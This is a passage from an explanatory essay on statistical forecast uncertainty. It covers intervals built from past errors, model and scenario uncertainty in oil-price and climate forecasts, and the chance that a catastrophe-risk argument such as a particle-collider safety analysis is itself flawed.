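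A simpler variant builds the interval from the distribution of past forecast errors instead of from the models' own intervals. Draper mentions that Williams and Goodman (1971) did this for economic forecasts. If 90% of earlier forecasts were between 30% too low and 40% too high, the forecaster applies those percentages to the new forecast. The resulting interval includes errors from wrong models, imprecise parameters and noise without separating them, and it works even when no model on the list is true.

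Draper suggests using the record in a similar way for physical constants. With the biased instrument, the prior for the bias had to come from outside the readings. Draper gives each experiment its own unknown bias, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates its spread from the disagreement between experiments. This method can only detect biases that differ between experiments.

Forecasting competitions measure coverage on a large scale. The organisers hold back the end of each time series for entrants to forecast. In the 2018 M4 competition, which used 100,000 series, entrants could also submit 95% intervals. The organisers, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, reported that the two most accurate methods came within about one percentage point of 95% coverage, and that these were the first methods they knew of that did not considerably underestimate the uncertainty. Coverage is worse in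 ordinary practice. In 2002, Rob Hyndman and colleagues found that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a standard method that weights recent observations more heavily, contained between 71% and 87% of held-back observations. These intervals left out uncertainty about the parameters and about the choice of model.

Both successful M4 methods used the whole collection of series to learn how to forecast each one. A forecaster with a single short series can't do that. The competition's horizons were also short, at most 18 months for monthly data.

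Long-range forecasts are much harder to test. Twenty starting years give 20 forecasts six years ahead, but the periods they cover overlap, and only about four are separate. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time still has a 13% chance that all four outcomes fall within the intervals.

Past forecast errors are a guide to future ones only if the conditions that produced them continue, and a test on past data can't check that assumption. The oil market is an example. Hoyler summarises an account by the energy analyst Arlon Tussing, who held that oil prices were stable for 40 years because the Texas Railroad Commission regulated production. A test on those decades would have measured the errors of forecasts made under regulation. By 1980 that system had ended, and the record of the new one consisted of two price shocks, in 1973 and 1979.

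### Possibilities missing from the list

Since all 12 scenarios made $13 unlikely, a forecaster might reserve some probability for an "other" category, but Draper concludes that the problem of how much to reserve and where to put it "has no solution". As an example, he asks what probability a forecaster should have given the 1973 oil embargo several years earlier.

The second question, where to put the probability, matters at least as much as the first. Suppose a forecaster in 1980 had given 5% to "other" and reduced the other probabilities in proportion. If the 5% is centered on $15 with a standard deviation of $5, the chance of a price of $14 or less rises from 1% to about 3%, while the variance rises only from 895 to 897. If the forecaster instead imagines a disaster and centers the 5% on $150, the variance rises to about 1,365, and the chance of $14 or less falls slightly. A larger variance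 is therefore not evidence that the forecaster has allowed for the right surprise. To put the probability at $15, the forecaster would have had to think of a price collapse, which would then have been a thirteenth scenario instead of an "other".

Draper quotes the statistician George Barnard's advice that people making a decision have to act as if they had covered all the possibilities, but should stay open to later evidence that they had not. In practice, this means publishing, with the forecast, a list of observations that would count against every possibility considered. For the oil forecast, one such observation would have been a price lower than any of the ten models gave for that year under any scenario.

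For a catastrophe, later evidence may come too late. The probability of something outside the analysis then needs a number, even a crude one.

### The chance that the whole argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

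P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million. The total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion, which adds almost nothing to it.

The correction only matters for extreme probabilities. If the reported probability had been 10%, the same flaw would change it by about a hundredth of a percentage point at most. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. A starting figure of one in a billion can hardly fall any further, so nearly any alternative raises it. The same holds in reverse for probabilities very close to 1. The biased instrument produced odds of 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 in favour of M1, which are far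 higher than anyone should report, because the chance of a mistake in the data or the software is much greater than 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹.

They find the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty too crude for this purpose, because it leaves out mistakes in the background theory and in the arithmetic. They divide the possible flaws into three:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which supplies additional heat.
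- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The probability that the argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct.

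Some evidence helps in estimating the chance of a flaw, though none of it measures quite the right quantity. A statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. In a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had errors, but many of these were slips in rounding or copying that need not have affected any conclusion. About 38% of retractions are not due to honest error, but many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound and call 1 in 1,000 rather optimistic.

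Another way to estimate the chance that an argument contains a mistake is to count its steps. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States used an argument of around 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

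The collider's history also provides direct evidence. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, recounts that a safety team first bounded the risk at 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, then changed the bound to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument from the Earth's survival ignored a selection effect, since nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing this flaw did not reveal a larger risk.

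The other number, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, has much weaker support. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be, yet the risk they add for a flawed argument is directly proportional to it. If it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in their example is about 2 in a billion, only twice the report's figure.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) leaves out the probability of disaster if the safety assessment is flawed. It puts the chance of an error in the assessment of the Large Hadron Collider at about 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and uses that chance as most of its upper bound on the risk. The bound is correct, but the risk would be that high only if a flawed assessment made disaster certain. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the activity dangerous, so the forecaster is left with whatever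 they would have believed without the argument, and that belief still needs reasons.

Ord and colleagues ask for those reasons but don't supply them. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of a flaw multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it is overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument.

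Critics say this reasoning could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure is right, the estimate is still about one in 10 million.

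Adding an independent argument reduces the risk of a flaw more than refining an existing one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The main safety paper on black holes at the LHC uses several arguments: that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. But arguments are seldom fully independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that two arguments both fail because of a shared mistake, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, and adding more arguments that rest on the same mistake can't reduce it below that. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a second team to argue that the danger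 is real.

### Widening a range by judgment

Official bodies face the same problem with less extreme probabilities. For its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had projections from several dozen climate models. It calculated the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their results and called it "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%. It did not treat the range as a 90% interval because there were further uncertainties and its confidence in the models was limited. Under the highest of its four emission scenarios, the likely warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 was 2.6 to 4.8°C.

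The size of this adjustment can be calculated for a normal distribution, in which the middle 90% lies within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean and the middle 66% within 0.95. If the range of 2.6–4.8°C has a probability of exactly 66%, the standard deviation is about 1.15°C instead of the 0.67°C implied by the models, and the variance is about three times as large. A 90% interval would then run from about 1.8 to 5.6°C. The label "likely" implies no more widening than this, because it means a probability of at least 66%.

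Expert judgment thus accounted for as much as two-thirds of the IPCC's total variance. Draper's 25% allowance for prediction error, also a judgment, accounted for a fifth of his. Both made these additions because the spread among models does not measure the errors they share. Unlike Draper, the IPCC reported each emission scenario separately and gave none a probability. This suits emissions, which depend partly on the governments that read the report. An oil importer in 1980 had no such control over OPEC's production and needed some idea of how likely each scenario was.

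In its 2021 report the IPCC combined the models with observed past warming and other evidence, and relied less on a uniform relabelling. It gave "very likely" ranges, meaning a probability of at least 90%. Models that warmed too fast over the historical period had less influence on the result, so the method is a form of testing on past data.

Some statisticians prefer to describe uncertainty about the model in words rather than assign probabilities to models. David Cox led a 1988 report that forecast AIDS cases in England and Wales with 11 models. The report separated random variation in the counts, errors in the estimated parameters and errors arising from the model. The last was the most important, and the report spent two pages on the models' strengths and weaknesses. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Cox doubted that probabilities for the models would have improved the report. He asked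 where they would have come from, and whether they would have brought "an air of bogus quantification".

Draper answered that the same question applies to the assumptions behind any analysis of observational data, and that a statistician who presents only a chart of 11 curves forces the decision-maker to weigh them by intuition. Cox's readers got each model's forecast and a reasoned account of its merits, which is most of what Draper asks for, but they did not get a set of weights they could dispute.

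### Whether wide intervals are any use

A common objection to widening a forecast's range is that nobody can act on the result. Hoyler made it in 1983, after collecting 36 forecasts of the 1990 oil price that ranged from $24 to $133 a barrel. He judged that such a range would not help policymakers much. Even the narrower range from seven models under the Stanford group's reference scenario, $37 to $66, was too broad to estimate the value of energy-saving research. Chris Glasbey and Gavin Gibson reported a similar case in the discussion of Draper's paper. The uncertainty in a study of the harm that genetically modified micro-organisms might do in the environment was so great that the predictions were practically useless.

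Draper concedes that wider intervals are unpopular because hedging is hard work, but he asks, "which is worse-widening the bands now, or missing the truth later?" How much the wider interval matters depends on the decision. Suppose a company borrows to build a plant that fails if oil falls below $20. The probability of that is about 0.5% if the $27–$51 band is treated as a normal distribution, and 5% under Draper's distribution. A lender would charge much more for the second risk. For a company that could absorb the loss and cares only about the average price, the two forecasts differ much less, at $39 and $46.

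A wide interval can also change what kind of action is sensible. In the AIDS example, Draper suggests that the government could have started with buildings that could serve as hospitals or for some other public purpose, then reviewed the forecasts a few years later, when some of the 11 curves would have become implausible. He also explains that preparing for the worst case is a poor general rule, because a government with a limited budget can't do it for every problem at once.

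Despite his complaint, Hoyler gave similar advice. He recommended two long-range models with very different forecasts. In one, by the economist Stephen Salant, oil prices eventually rise at no more than the rate of interest. In the other, Tussing's, they fall to between $10 and $18, a range that turned out to include the 1986 price. Hoyler did not choose between them. He argued that sudden supply interruptions were the more urgent danger, and recommended planning the oil stockpile with a model that takes the policymaker's own probabilities for such interruptions as inputs. In that model, releasing the stockpile quickly during a crisis is best for the country even if the policymaker is pessimistic about the chance of further crises.
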